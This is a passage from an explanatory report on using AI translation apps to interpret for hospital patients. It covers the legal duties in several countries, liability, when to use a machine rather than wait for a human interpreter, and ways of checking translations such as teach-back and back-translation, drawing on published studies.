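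The December 2024 language letter also seems to remain in effect. HHS's *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026) lists older documents that OCR withdrew or disavowed, and the letter is not among them.

President Trump's March 2025 order making English the official language is addressed to federal agencies, and Youdelman and de Kervor conclude that it has no effect on healthcare providers' duties under civil rights law. It did lead the Department of Justice to withdraw its 2002 guidance on language access. Hospitals answer to HHS, but they have lost a document their lawyers could consult.

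A change in July 2026 may matter more. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. HHS's Title VI regulations used to cover policies that harmed a group even if nobody intended it (disparate impact). HHS ended that liability on 23 July. OCR now has to find intentional discrimination under Title VI, although it can use statistics as part of the evidence. According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, the deleted provisions include one against methods of administration that have a discriminatory effect. HHS's older *Summary of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients Regarding Title VI* based language access on the HHS regulation containing that kind of provision.

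The interpreter rule is a separate regulation, and HHS's announcement doesn't mention amending it. The rule sets out specific duties, so OCR can simply check whether a hospital offered a qualified interpreter. But Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI. A hospital under investigation could now argue that the duty to offer an interpreter goes beyond banning intentional discrimination, and therefore beyond what Congress authorised. It is hard to predict how a court would rule.

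According to the National Law Review, patients and other private individuals have been unable to sue under Title VI's disparate-impact regulations since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, which left enforcement to federal agencies. When the Justice Department rescinded its own disparate-impact regulations, the National Health Law Program objected in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* that people with limited English were losing a way to challenge policies that harm them without overt discrimination.

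OCR still pursues hospitals over communication failures. In September 2026 it reached an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital about a deaf patient in the emergency department (HHS, 2026), but that case concerned disability, where the law is more settled. OCR does not appear to have published any enforcement action over machine interpreting, so its reading of the machine clause remains untested.

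### State laws

States can add to the federal duties but can't remove any of them. Nguyen describes the measures in Texas and California relevant to AI interpreting. CalMatters' *AB 1242* and FastDemocracy's *HB 7931* (2026) track the two bills that have not become law.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | A disclaimer on AI-generated patient communications that no human has reviewed | In force since January 2025 |
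| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Telling patients when their care or treatment involves AI | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 1242 | Would have excluded AI without human review from the terms "qualified interpreter" and "qualified translator" | Held in committee on 13 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island H 7931 | Would make hospitals provide certified interpreters, or qualified ones where a language has no certification | Introduced in February 2026, hearing set for 19 March, no vote recorded |

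Whether AB 3030 covers interpreting is debatable. The doctor supplies the content and the software supplies only the Spanish or Burmese words, so a hospital could say that the AI did not generate the communication. Still, giving the disclaimer is easier than arguing later about whether it was required. The law requires it at the beginning and end of spoken communications, along with instructions for reaching a human. These patients would not understand an English disclaimer, and a live machine translation of it could contain the kind of errors it warns about. A recording made by a professional in each language avoids both problems and would also serve for the Texas disclosure.

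AB 1242 would have placed most of its duties on state agencies and the departments of California's health agency, a narrower scope than the publicity suggests. It might not have changed much for a private hospital. The legislature's two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

The summary of the Rhode Island bill does not mention AI, but a duty to provide a certified interpreter would rule out most uses of software. That duty could also be very hard to meet. Very few interpreters hold a Vietnamese certificate, for example, and the exception for languages without a certification exam would presumably not apply, because Vietnamese has one. A hospital might have to turn down a good interpreter who is not certified. Unless the state also paid for training, the bill would set a standard for interpreters without doing much to increase their number.

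### Canada, England and Australia

Canada has no general counterpart to the American duty. According to Brandenberger and colleagues, the Canadian Charter gives people a right to an interpreter in legal proceedings but not in healthcare, and provinces, cities and hospitals decide what to fund. Their study cites a 1997 Supreme Court case, *Eldridge*, for the principle that public healthcare need not cover every service, but omits that the court required sign-language interpreting for deaf patients who needed it to communicate effectively. As in the United States, deaf patients have the stronger legal claim.

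In Canada, few patients can demand an interpreter, so the legal question is mostly whether the clinician acted reasonably. Brandenberger and colleagues see no reason to reject translation apps outright when no professional interpreter is available. They recommend that hospitals write their own guidelines and that clinicians explain the risks and alternatives and get the patient's consent. Getting consent through the same app is circular because the patient must rely on the app to understand its risks, but a few risks stated in plain language are easier to translate than a conversation about surgery.

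In its 2018 guidance for buyers of primary care interpreting, NHS England advised against automated services such as Google Translate because nobody could assure their quality. That objection still applies to Burmese, but the guidance predates every system now in use. In its code of conduct, Australia's Medical Board expects doctors to use qualified interpreters when patients need them. Ahpra, Australia's regulator of health professions, has advised that practitioners remain responsible for the care they give, whatever AI they use. These professional standards contain no detailed rule on machine interpreting, and they leave more to the clinician's judgement than 45 CFR 92.201 does.

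### When an interpreting tool becomes a medical device

Medical-device law may not cover interpreting software. In both the European Union and the United States, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, and the American definition is similar. A tool that its maker sells only for carrying speech between two people has a purpose closer to a telephone's, so it is probably not a medical device. If so, no device regulator will have checked its accuracy.

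An interpreting product that also summarises a patient's symptoms, suggests a diagnosis or marks a complaint as urgent may count as a medical device. In the EU, a medical device that relies on AI and needs outside assessment is also classed as high-risk under the AI Act, which brings further duties.

California will make a similar distinction from January 2027. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* describes two laws on AI that produces a prediction, recommendation or analysis to aid clinical decisions. Developers and healthcare providers will have to take reasonable steps to find and reduce biased effects, and providers will also have to make sure that clinicians keep their independent judgement. Plain interpreting doesn't obviously fit the definition, but an interpreter app that drafts a triage note probably does. A hospital should therefore check every enabled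 function against the definition, and check again after each update.

### Who answers for a mistranslation

If an app's mistake injures a patient in the United States, the hospital would answer to the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) for any failure to offer a qualified interpreter, even if another company made the app. A contract can require the vendor to reimburse the hospital, but it can't transfer the hospital's duty to the vendor.

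The patient would more likely sue for malpractice. Brandenberger and colleagues describe the usual standard as what a reasonable clinician would do in similar circumstances with similar resources. A doctor who used the app when a telephone interpreter was available would struggle to meet that standard. The defence would be much stronger if no interpreter was available and the patient was deteriorating, especially if the doctor knew how well the app performed in the patient's language. A doctor who knew how poorly Google Translate had performed in Burmese tests could hardly claim to have trusted it in that language.

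Past cases support the emphasis on whether an interpreter was available. Youdelman and de Kervor cite 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 that involved significant language barriers and together cost more than $5 million in damages, settlements and legal fees. In 32 of them, the providers had not used competent interpreters. Relatives or friends interpreted in 12 cases, and two of those interpreters were minors. The cases predate today's AI, but a lawyer could similarly argue that a clinician who used an app should have called someone qualified.

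The vendor's liability is less settled. American courts have little experience with injury claims over AI translation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will be able to claim from the maker without proving negligence, but must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm. A maker might argue that some errors are normal for any translation system, or that its instructions warned against medical use.

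Using a translation app can create liability for privacy breaches even when the translation is perfect. Many apps send speech to the developer's servers, so a nurse who uses a free app on a personal phone may be sharing a patient's diagnosis with a company that has no agreement with the hospital. In the United States, a vendor that handles identifiable patient information for a hospital generally needs a contract that complies with HIPAA, the federal privacy law. In Canada, Brandenberger and colleagues warn that a hospital could be liable if staff turn to unapproved apps because the hospital gave them nothing better. They suggest that staff use a version of such an app hosted on a private server and avoid speaking names or other identifiers into it.

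A hospital that deletes every recording immediately protects patients from a leak, but it also destroys the best evidence of what they heard from the interpreting app. The hospital needs to decide how long to keep recordings, and who may hear them, before the first patient uses the app.

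## Choosing between the machine, a stopgap and waiting for a human

A hospital can approve an app and decide what to do with the recordings, but a nurse or doctor still has to choose how to talk to each patient. That choice depends on how the app compares with the other options available at the time. The same app could be right for a man with chest pain at 3 a.m. and wrong for him at 10 a.m., when a telephone interpreter would answer within a minute.

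### The options

| Option | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Professional by telephone or video now | Almost any conversation | Slow or missing for some languages |
| Clinician who speaks the language | Almost any conversation in that clinician's field | Nobody may have tested the clinician's fluency |
| Machine | Short, plain exchanges in a language it handles well | Fluent mistakes that neither side can hear |
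| Relative or other ad hoc interpreter | Urgent facts, background, comfort | Omissions, answering for the patient, no privacy |
| Relative and machine together | Urgent facts when the relative lacks medical words | The relative may control what the machine hears |
| Gestures and pictures | Showing where it hurts or what will happen next | No way to convey dates, reasons or "not" |
| Waiting for a human | Anything that will keep | Illness gets worse, or the patient leaves |

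A professional interpreter or fluent clinician who is available within a minute or two is nearly always the best choice, so staff should start the call before they open an app. They can also combine options, such as having a nurse point to the chest and attach the leads for a heart tracing (ECG) while a colleague dials.

Staff in a hurry often do not call an interpreter. In *Language interpretation conditions and boundaries in multilingual and multicultural emergency healthcare*, a Swedish study, ambulance staff described relying on family members or neighbours, and one said they could spend five minutes at most finding an interpreter. A clinician in *Migrant-friendly hospitals* said that nobody would wait two hours for an interpreter in the middle of the night. Both positions are reasonable if the only interpreter has to travel, but they are weaker where a telephone service answers quickly.

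A relative is a poor choice for interpreting anything the patient may want to keep from the family, such as a pregnancy or violence at home. A machine may be better for these topics. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, caregivers and clinicians were open to using AI for some sensitive topics and for quick questions to nurses. They were also open to using it during evenings and weekends, when they thought interpreters were harder to get.

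### When a relative and AI interpret together

Pairing a relative with an app seems like a good compromise, since the relative knows the patient and the app covers more medical terms. Geng and Zhu (2026) studied this practice in *TCM practitioners' perspectives on AI-assisted ad hoc interpreting in China*. In March 2026 they telephoned 20 top-grade public hospitals in four large Chinese cities. None routinely provided professional interpreters for international patients, and staff said an ad hoc interpreter using AI was the most common arrangement.

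The researchers then interviewed 21 practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine who had treated foreign patients this way in the previous six months. The interpreters used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Doubao.

The practitioners' main complaint was that interpreters left things out. A patient would talk at length and the interpreter would pass on one short sentence, so the practitioner couldn't tell what was missing. Some interpreters, particularly relatives, answered questions for the patient. The AI also made mistakes. It once confused urination with defecation. Another time, an app translated *shanghuo*, a traditional diagnosis of excess heat, as "inflammation", and the patient kept asking about antibiotics.

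Practitioners adapted by asking fewer follow-up questions and leaving out explanations they would have given a Chinese patient. One described prescribing milder remedies to avoid risk, knowing they might work less well. Counting translation errors would not detect this kind of harm, because practitioners avoided saying things that might have been mistranslated.

Using the two together can also combine their privacy problems. Some patients would not discuss sex or family matters in front of a friend or colleague, and others avoided private questions because they did not trust the AI with their data.

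These are recollections from practitioners who recruited one another. Geng and Zhu did not record consultations or interview patients, so the study can't show whether a relative with AI does better or worse than a relative alone. Traditional Chinese medicine also has unusually many terms with no English equivalent. Most practitioners still considered the arrangement necessary, and one called it "better than nothing at all". Another said it had gradually become routine, and that managers accepted this because they had no alternative.

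Much of the trouble seems to arise when a relative is interpreting and decides when to consult the AI. The relative can use it to look up a word, but the AI can't restore a sentence it never received. It would probably be safer for the doctor and patient to speak directly to the app while the relative listens and corrects it. The relative could then leave out less, and might catch some of the app's mistakes. This arrangement needs testing, and it would still be unsuitable for private questions.

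### Comparing the likely losses

A rough calculation helps to compare the options:

Expected loss = harm of delay + Σ (chance of error × chance it goes unnoticed × harm)

Σ means adding up the results for every possible mistake. The clinician works out the total for each option and chooses the option with the lowest. The harm of delay covers only what staff can't start without a conversation. An error "goes unnoticed" if nobody catches it in time to prevent the harm.

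The three cases below use numbers chosen only to show how the comparison works. Harm is measured in points, with a wasted half hour counting as 1 and a death as 100,000. In the first case, a man arrives at triage with chest pain and an interpreter is fifteen minutes away. In the second, a surgeon needs a patient's consent to an operation tomorrow and can get an interpreter this afternoon. In the third, a patient needs directions to the X-ray department, and an interpreter would take fifteen minutes.

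| Possible error | Chance with machine | Chance with interpreter | Chance it goes unnoticed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain: wrong symptom or starting time | 10% | 1% | 25% | 100 |
| Chest pain: missed blood thinner | 5% | 0.5% | 25% | 500 |
| Consent: a misunderstanding that would change the decision | 10% | 2% | 60% with machine, 40% with interpreter | 500 |
| X-ray: wrong turning | 5% | 0.5% | 50% | 1 |

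These figures produce the following totals:

| Case | Machine now | Wait for the interpreter | What would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 8.75 | 20 for delay + 0.9 for errors = 20.9 | A much shorter wait, or more errors going unnoticed |
| Consent | 30 | 1 for delay + 4 for errors = 5 | A delay that costs more than 26 |
| X-ray | 0.025 | 0.5 for delay, almost nothing for errors | An error about 20 times as harmful |

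For the man with chest pain, the fifteen-minute wait scores 20 points, equivalent to a 1-in-5,000 risk of death. The app's two errors score 2.5 points (10% × 25% × 100) and 6.25 points (5% × 25% × 500), a total of 8.75, so the nurse should use the app, as long as the interpreter is still coming.

The 25% figure depends on the interpreter going over the same questions on arrival. If staff cancel the interpreter because the app seems to be working, and 90% of its errors then go unnoticed, the app's loss rises to 31.5 and waiting would have been better. The two options break even when about 60% of the app's errors go unnoticed.

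Other numbers can also reverse the answer. If the harm of waiting builds up evenly, the nurse should wait for an interpreter who is less than about six minutes away. If an ECG and pointing remove most of the danger, so that the harm of waiting is 5 points instead of 20, waiting has the lower loss, at 5.9 compared with 8.75 for the app. The patient's language matters too. In early 2026, Google Translate made serious errors three times as often in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili as in Spanish and Vietnamese. Tripling the app's error rates would raise its loss to about 26, so the same nurse might be right to use the app when the patient speaks Spanish but wait for an interpreter when the patient speaks Burmese.

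The case for waiting is much clearer when a patient must consent to tomorrow's operation. Waiting until the afternoon takes little more than half an hour of rearranging, while a patient who misunderstands may agree to something they would have refused. A better app is unlikely to change the answer, because its error rate would have to fall below 1.7%. That is lower than the interpreter's own 2% because the interpreter is more likely to notice that the patient is confused. A change in the patient's condition is a more realistic reason to use the app. If an infected appendix may burst before anyone can interpret, the harm from delay could easily exceed 26 points.

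Directions to the X-ray department are an easy case for the machine, although it is better for a porter to walk the patient there. If the radiographer then uses the same phone to ask whether the patient might be pregnant, the risk is greater, because a mistake could do serious harm rather than waste half an hour.

Nobody has good figures for most of these quantities, and a triage nurse won't stop to calculate expected losses. But the guesses matter more in some cases than in others. The app's expected loss would have to fall sixfold to make it the better choice for consent, and rise twentyfold to make it the worse one for directions. With chest pain, a twofold or threefold change would reverse the choice, so the nurse needs to know how long the interpreter will take and how well the app handles the language.

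The calculation also leaves out the long-term effect of many such choices on human interpreting services. *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, a 2026 viewpoint article, focuses on this effect. It explicitly sets aside whether AI can be better than no interpreting, and argues against making AI an acceptable substitute in routine care. A clinician could accept that argument and still use the app for the man with chest pain.

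### Questions to ask, in order

The same comparison can become a short series of questions.

1. Can staff reach a professional in time? "In time" means before waiting does more harm than the machine's likely mistakes. If the answer is yes, staff should use the professional for anything clinical and can skip the rest.

2. How bad would an undetected error be? Staff should think of the worst plausible mistake in this particular exchange, such as a lost "not" or a wrong number. For a meal order, the patient gets the wrong lunch. For insulin, the patient could die.

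3. Could someone still put it right? A professional can telephone tomorrow to correct the date of an appointment. Nobody can undo an operation, and a patient who has gone home with the wrong instructions may take several doses before anyone calls.

4. Has anyone tested this system in this language? The test should cover both directions and, ideally, the patient's dialect. If there is no test, staff should assume that errors are common, however natural the voice sounds.

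5. Is the conversation emotional or complex, or is it about capacity or consent? Capacity is the ability to understand and weigh a decision. A clinician judges it partly from how the patient talks, and a machine can make a confused answer sound orderly or an orderly one sound confused.

6. Does the patient agree? A refusal rules the machine out, but agreement doesn't make it safe. If the earlier answers point to a human, a patient's willingness to use the app doesn't change them.

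The interpreting profession has given the most thought to the last question. In *Guidance For Healthcare Organizations Evaluating the Potential Use of AI-generated Interpreting*, written for NCIHC, Roat (2024) asks hospitals how they will let patients and clinicians accept or decline AI at each use. In *AUSIT Position Statement*, written for Australia's professional body for translators and interpreters, Hlavac (2025) says people must be able to decline AI without penalty and switch to a human at any time.

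"Without penalty" is hard to achieve during a shortage because the alternative to the app may be a two-hour wait. Staff can at least give the patient an honest estimate of the wait and keep their place in the queue.

### Three groups of conversations

The answers sort most conversations into three groups.

| Group | Typical conversations |
|---|---|
| Machine acceptable | Directions, appointment times, meals, whether the patient wants a blanket, how long the wait will be |
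| Machine only as a bridge until a human joins | First questions about chest pain or a feverish child, urgent test results, pain relief, most history-taking, most advice on medicines |
| Human required | Consent to an operation, capacity, a serious new diagnosis, suicide risk, suspected abuse, end-of-life care |

The groups classify conversations rather than patients, so one patient can have all three kinds in an hour. The groups are meant for languages that the machine handles reasonably well. If the machine hasn't been tested in the patient's language, even an appointment time is worth writing down in figures.

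Suicide risk assessment belongs in the last group because it depends on small differences in wording, such as whether someone wishes to be dead or plans to act. An untrained human interpreter isn't enough either. In *Patient and clinician experiences of language barriers*, a study of public mental health care in Qatar, a psychologist said poor interpreting had caused clinicians to miss such details "many times".

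When a human interpreter is required but none is available, the clinician should normally postpone the decision. If postponing would hurt the patient more than the machine's likely mistakes, the clinician should use the machine as a stopgap, and only for what can't wait. For example, the clinician can use it to tell a bleeding patient that the team has to operate now, but should leave the conversation about follow-up treatment until an interpreter joins.

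Using the machine as a stopgap also assumes that a human interpreter will eventually take over. For a Khmu speaker, that interpreter may be days away or may never be found, so the clinician has to make smaller decisions. It makes sense to choose treatments that staff can stop or reverse, use pictures and a relative as well as the machine, and see the patient again sooner than usual.

### How published frameworks compare

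Several published frameworks use similar levels. Kokorelias and colleagues propose one for health systems. LanguageLine, a large company that sells both human and AI interpreting, has another. Haynes describes the one used by Opalite, an AI interpreting start-up. The SAFE-AI Task Force, a US-based group of interpreters, language companies and researchers, offers a decision model in *Interpreting with Integrity* (2024).

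| Framework | Machine | In between | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokorelias and colleagues | Scheduling, administrative notices, general information | Routine discharge instructions and standard patient education, with checks | Consent, complex diagnoses, mental health, end of life |
| LanguageLine | Booking an appointment, checking a balance | Benefits and billing disputes, where a human often has to step in | Emergency care, mental health, legal advice |
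| Opalite, in Haynes | Routine reminders, educational content | Non-urgent clinical discussions, flagged for human review | Complex or sensitive conversations, also flagged for human review |
| SAFE-AI Task Force | Low-risk, simple content | Low-risk, complex content, with human oversight if the AI can handle it | Everything else |

They agree about the lowest and highest risks. Machines can book appointments, and conversations about consent, mental health or dying need a person. This agreement is weaker than it looks because it depends largely on how "low risk" and "high risk" are defined. According to Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, the SAFE-AI group's later toolkit has a five-point risk scale but leaves each organisation to define those terms for itself.

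Professional bodies tend to be stricter. NAATI, which certifies interpreters in Australia, says nobody should use AI in high-risk assignments without expert supervision by a certified practitioner. Hlavac's statement sets out six degrees of supervision for interpreting, from a human working alone to a machine working alone. In between, an interpreter might follow the machine live and correct it, or monitor it and repair misunderstandings afterwards. For written translation, the statement describes the kind of work that suits three of its five levels, but it gives no such advice for interpreting, which is the advice a hospital most needs.

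The American Translators Association considers AI good enough for travel reservations but human expertise essential when someone's well-being is at stake. In its official statement on AI, it treats all of healthcare as high-stakes. That is too broad, since booking a scan is no harder to interpret than booking a hotel room. Professional bodies like this one represent people whose work AI threatens, and Opalite and LanguageLine have products to sell, so none of them is a neutral judge of which tasks AI should handle.

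Health systems also set different limits on AI. Asian Health Services, a clinic network in Oakland, and the Health Plan of San Joaquin use AI to draft written translations but not to interpret. Contra Costa's policy requires human involvement in all direct communication with patients, but gives clinicians limited discretion in emergencies. If no interpreter is available, they may use AI to share laboratory results or treatment instructions.

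#### Emergencies

LanguageLine assigns emergency care to humans, while Singh and colleagues suggest urgent and after-hours care as a possible role for AI when interpreters are late or unavailable. They are comparing AI with different alternatives. LanguageLine has thousands of interpreters on the telephone, so it can assume that one will answer. The SAFE-AI model is built on the same assumption. It starts with risk and sends everything that isn't low-risk to a human, with no step for checking whether one is available. It works well for planning a service but doesn't help a night nurse who can't reach an interpreter.

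The public seems to share LanguageLine's view. In a survey that the SAFE-AI group launched in November 2023, 40% of 243 end users thought automated interpreting mostly or totally suitable for non-urgent conversations, but 26% thought so for urgent ones. Only 8% of respondents agreed that a machine interpreter was better than none. Those opinions predate the current systems. The respondents also treated urgency only as a reason for caution, but urgency makes both mistakes and delays more harmful.

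#### Advice on medicines

Kokorelias and colleagues would allow AI for routine discharge instructions, which usually include medicines, if staff check the result. Contra Costa allows AI for treatment instructions only in an emergency. Opalite's framework would probably flag a conversation about tablets for human review. Under the SAFE-AI model, the decision depends on whether somebody rates that conversation as low-risk.

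The specific drug is a better guide than the category. For a child's paracetamol, a nurse can mark the line on the syringe and watch the parent fill it, so the nurse will probably notice a wrong number. With insulin, a blood thinner or chemotherapy, a professional should explain the dose before the patient takes any at home. For most other medicines, staff can use the machine first and have an interpreter call before the next dose is due. Using a relative instead also carries risks. *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment* reports research linking ad hoc interpreters to poor explanations of side effects.

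#### Routine history-taking

None of the frameworks deals clearly with routine questions about symptoms and past illness. Kokorelias and colleagues include history-taking in their paper's scope but leave it out of their risk table. LanguageLine gives examples of billing disputes and emergency care, but nothing in between. Opalite's middle level presumably covers such questions, and its customers already use the product in clinical discussions.

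A doctor can reasonably use an interpreting app for the routine questions in a history, such as whether the patient has run out of tablets, because they are predictable and the doctor can repeat them. But the doctor should ask about new symptoms through a human interpreter before deciding that nothing else is wrong. Most of the information in a history comes from the patient, and apps have generally done worse at interpreting patients into English than doctors out of it. A doctor also can't know that a history is routine until it is over. Someone who comes in for a blood-pressure check may mention that their chest tightens on the stairs, and if the app drops that remark, the doctor will still think the visit is routine.

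## Checking the conversation and handing over to a human

A doctor who speaks no Spanish can judge whether a patient's translated answer makes sense, but can't tell what question the patient heard. The patient has the same problem in reverse. The most useful safeguards therefore give each person something to check in their own language, or replace words with something both can see.

### What a clinician can notice

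*Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* gives an example of an error that a clinician would be unlikely to catch. A patient describes chest tightness with an idiom, and the software translates it as "discomfort" rather than "pressure". Patients often report discomfort, so the clinician may put off further tests.

| Error | Would the clinician notice? |
|---|---|
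| "Congestion" becomes a traffic jam and the patient looks baffled | Usually |
| The machine drops part of a long answer | Sometimes, if the translation is much shorter than the answer |
| "Four days" becomes "ten days" | Only if it conflicts with something else |
| A lost "not" produces the answer the doctor expected | Hardly ever |
| The patient hears the wrong dose and says "yes" | No |

Clinicians are therefore best at catching absurd errors, which are the least likely to change treatment. Medical knowledge helps them notice an impossible dose or a symptom that doesn't fit, but it also makes a plausible mistake easier to accept. A smooth voice doesn't help them spot errors either, and Briva-Iglesias calls fluency an unreliable proxy for safety.

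*Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi, 2022) reports that clinicians already improvise checks by using back-translation and gestures and by testing whether the patient has understood. The steps below arrange such checks in sequence.

### Starting the conversation

Staff should first play a professionally recorded message telling the patient that a machine is interpreting, that it can make mistakes, and that a human interpreter is free of charge. The patient also needs a way to ask for a human that doesn't depend on the app, such as a card to hold up.

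Next, staff should test the sound in both directions. "Please raise your left hand" is a good test of what the patient hears, because staff can see the result. To test the other direction, they can ask for the patient's date of birth and compare the answer with the record. If either test fails twice, the app is unsuitable for this patient in this room.

The clinician should then speak in short, complete sentences, with one idea in each, and pause after every sentence. In Feinberg and colleagues' test, the app garbled the headache instruction. A safer version would be "Take one tablet every morning. Take it on days with a headache. Take it on days without a headache."

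Sentences can also be too short. "Any congestion?" gives the software almost no context, so it is more likely to be mistranslated than "Is your nose blocked?" Questions also need to be narrow. A clinician can't easily make a worried patient speak in short sentences, but "When did the pain start?" will usually get a shorter answer than "What happened?"

The evidence for this advice is indirect. Feinberg and colleagues didn't test shorter versions of their long passages. *Simple Patient Care Instructions Translate Best*, by Miller, Harvey and colleagues, supports plain wording, but for written instructions that Google Translate put into Spanish. One certain advantage of short sentences is that people can repeat or check them one at a time.

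### Names, doses, numbers, sides and "not"

A few details are worth checking separately because one wrong word can do serious harm. Repeating them through the same app is a weak check because the app may make the same mistake again.

| Detail | Weak check | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a medicine | "Do you take warfarin?" | The patient shows the box and staff copy the name |
| Dose | "Two tablets, okay?" | The patient counts out the tablets or fills the syringe |
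| Number or date | Saying it again | Staff write the figure or point to a calendar |
| Side of the body | "The left knee?" | The patient puts a hand on the knee |
| "Not" | "You haven't eaten today?" | "When did you last eat?", with a clock to point to |

Negative questions are risky even when the translation is accurate. In Mandarin and Korean, for instance, "yes" in reply to "You haven't eaten?" often means "That's right, I haven't." Asking for a time, as in "When did you last eat?", avoids the problem.

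### Teach-back and the record

In teach-back, the clinician asks patients to say in their own words what they have understood and what they will do. This tests the explanation as well as the translation, so it can reveal confusion that comparing the texts would not. A human interpreter can spot that confusion while relaying the patient's reply. But when the same software translates both the instruction and the reply, two errors can cancel out and hide the misunderstanding.

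Suppose a doctor gives a laxative to a patient from Spain and says, "Take this if you are constipated." The app translates this as "Tome esto si está constipado," but in Spain "constipado" means having a cold. The patient repeats the instruction as "si estoy constipado", and the app translates it back as "if I am constipated." The teach-back misses the misunderstanding, and the patient will take the laxative for a cold.

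Asking the patient to show the problem would catch this, because the patient would point to their nose. "What will you feel when you need this medicine?" might also work, since it requires different words. If the instruction involves an action, the patient should do it in front of the clinician. "Do you understand?" is nearly useless, because a patient who has misunderstood can sincerely say yes.

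Afterwards, the clinician should record that a machine interpreted, naming the app, its version and the language setting. The record should also include the start and end times, the patient's agreement, any attempt to reach a human interpreter, and which facts staff confirmed by other means. The next doctor needs to know whether a certified interpreter or an app supplied a statement such as "Patient denies chest pain", because it reads the same in the notes either way. If another AI system drafts the notes, it may work from machine-translated speech, and Briva-Iglesias warns that the errors then accumulate.

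### How a back-translation can mislead

Back-translation lets speakers compare their own words with what comes back, but it can fail in both directions:

| Doctor's words | What the patient hears | Back-translation | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take this if you are constipated. | Tome esto si está constipado. | Take this if you are constipated. | It looks right, but a patient from Spain hears "if you have a cold" |
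| Are you dizzy? | ¿Está mareado? | Are you seasick? | It looks wrong, but the Spanish is fine |

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, found that a back-translation can hide errors in a bad translation or make a good one look wrong. The website Babelfish translated "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese, "melharuco para o tat", and then back into perfect English. It also produced an acceptable Italian version of "Select this link to look at our home page", which came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Across 20 longer translations, the automatic score of the back-translation was almost unrelated to the score of the translation itself. Babelfish is long obsolete, and Somers cautioned that the scores rewarded matching words even when the sentence made no sense.

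Modern software makes fewer crude errors, but it can hide an error by producing the sentence its training makes likely. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) demonstrated this with farm machinery manuals by planting errors in translations into 24 languages, such as a changed number, a missing "not", or "must" weakened to "should". After further training on the manufacturer's manuals, a small language model hid many of these errors when it translated the text back into English. It did worst with weakened obligations, even though its translation quality scores had risen.

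The size of that effect may differ in medicine or with larger models. But a hospital could have the same problem if it trained a translation model on its own standard instructions. So could a clinic that asks a general chatbot to back-translate within the same conversation, because the chatbot can copy the doctor's original sentence. A separate system that receives only the translated sentence is a better choice for back-translation.

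A back-translation also has to go to the original speaker, in their own language, because only they know what they meant. When a patient answers a question, for example, the patient has to check the back-translation, since the doctor can't tell whether it is right. Checking every sentence this way would make the conversation too slow, so it makes sense to save it for sentences that affect treatment.

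### The 2023 experiment with doctors

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether doctors could spot dangerous translations in a language they didn't know. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences into Chinese from six real emergency department discharge instructions at the University of California, San Francisco. Three bilingual doctors then rated how adequate and how potentially harmful each translation was. They judged 13 of the 28 inadequate, and found that nine of the 28 carried a moderate to life-threatening risk.

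The team recruited 65 doctors who spoke English but no Chinese. For each sentence, the doctors decided whether they would give the translation to a patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They did this first without help, then again with one of two randomly assigned aids. Thirty-five doctors saw a back-translation by Google Translate. The other 30 saw an automatic quality estimate, which a model produces by comparing the original with the translation. The estimate appeared as one of three labels: the translation kept the meaning, kept most of it, or missed significant parts.

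The paper lists results for seven sentences:

| Sentence, shortened | Risk from the translation | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics at stated doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
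| Fainting due to a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkiller: do not drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Across the six riskier sentences in the table, doctors with back-translations made the right decision 87% of the time on average, compared with 46% for those with quality estimates. Doctors did worse with the estimates partly because the estimates labelled two of the nine risky translations as consistent with the original.

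Quality estimates did better, however, on the overall measure, which added a doctor's confidence to the score for each right decision and subtracted it for each wrong one. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimates, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translations, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Back-translation helped doctors reject bad translations, while quality estimates did more to help them accept good ones.

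In a live conversation, catching bad translations matters more than recognizing good ones. Rejecting a good translation means taking time to repeat the sentence, whereas accepting a bad one could cause an overdose. Yet the doctors with quality estimates were more confident about using the systems in practice, with an average rating of 2.6 out of 5, than those with back-translations, who averaged 1.6.

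The results probably overstate how well back-translation would work in a clinic. About a third of the sentences were risky because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult ones. In an earlier study the team cites, about 8% of Chinese sentences were potentially harmful. People who keep finding errors stay suspicious, but a busy doctor who has seen 20 good sentences in a row may stop reading carefully. The doctors also read the text at their own pace, and no group reread the sentences without an aid.

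### Newer tests of back-translation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared more kinds of help. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to judge whether 20 translated sentences about COVID-19 were safe to share or needed a bilingual reviewer. The sentences were split evenly between the two, so guessing would get 50% right.

| Help | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong after seeing it |
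|---|---|---|
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
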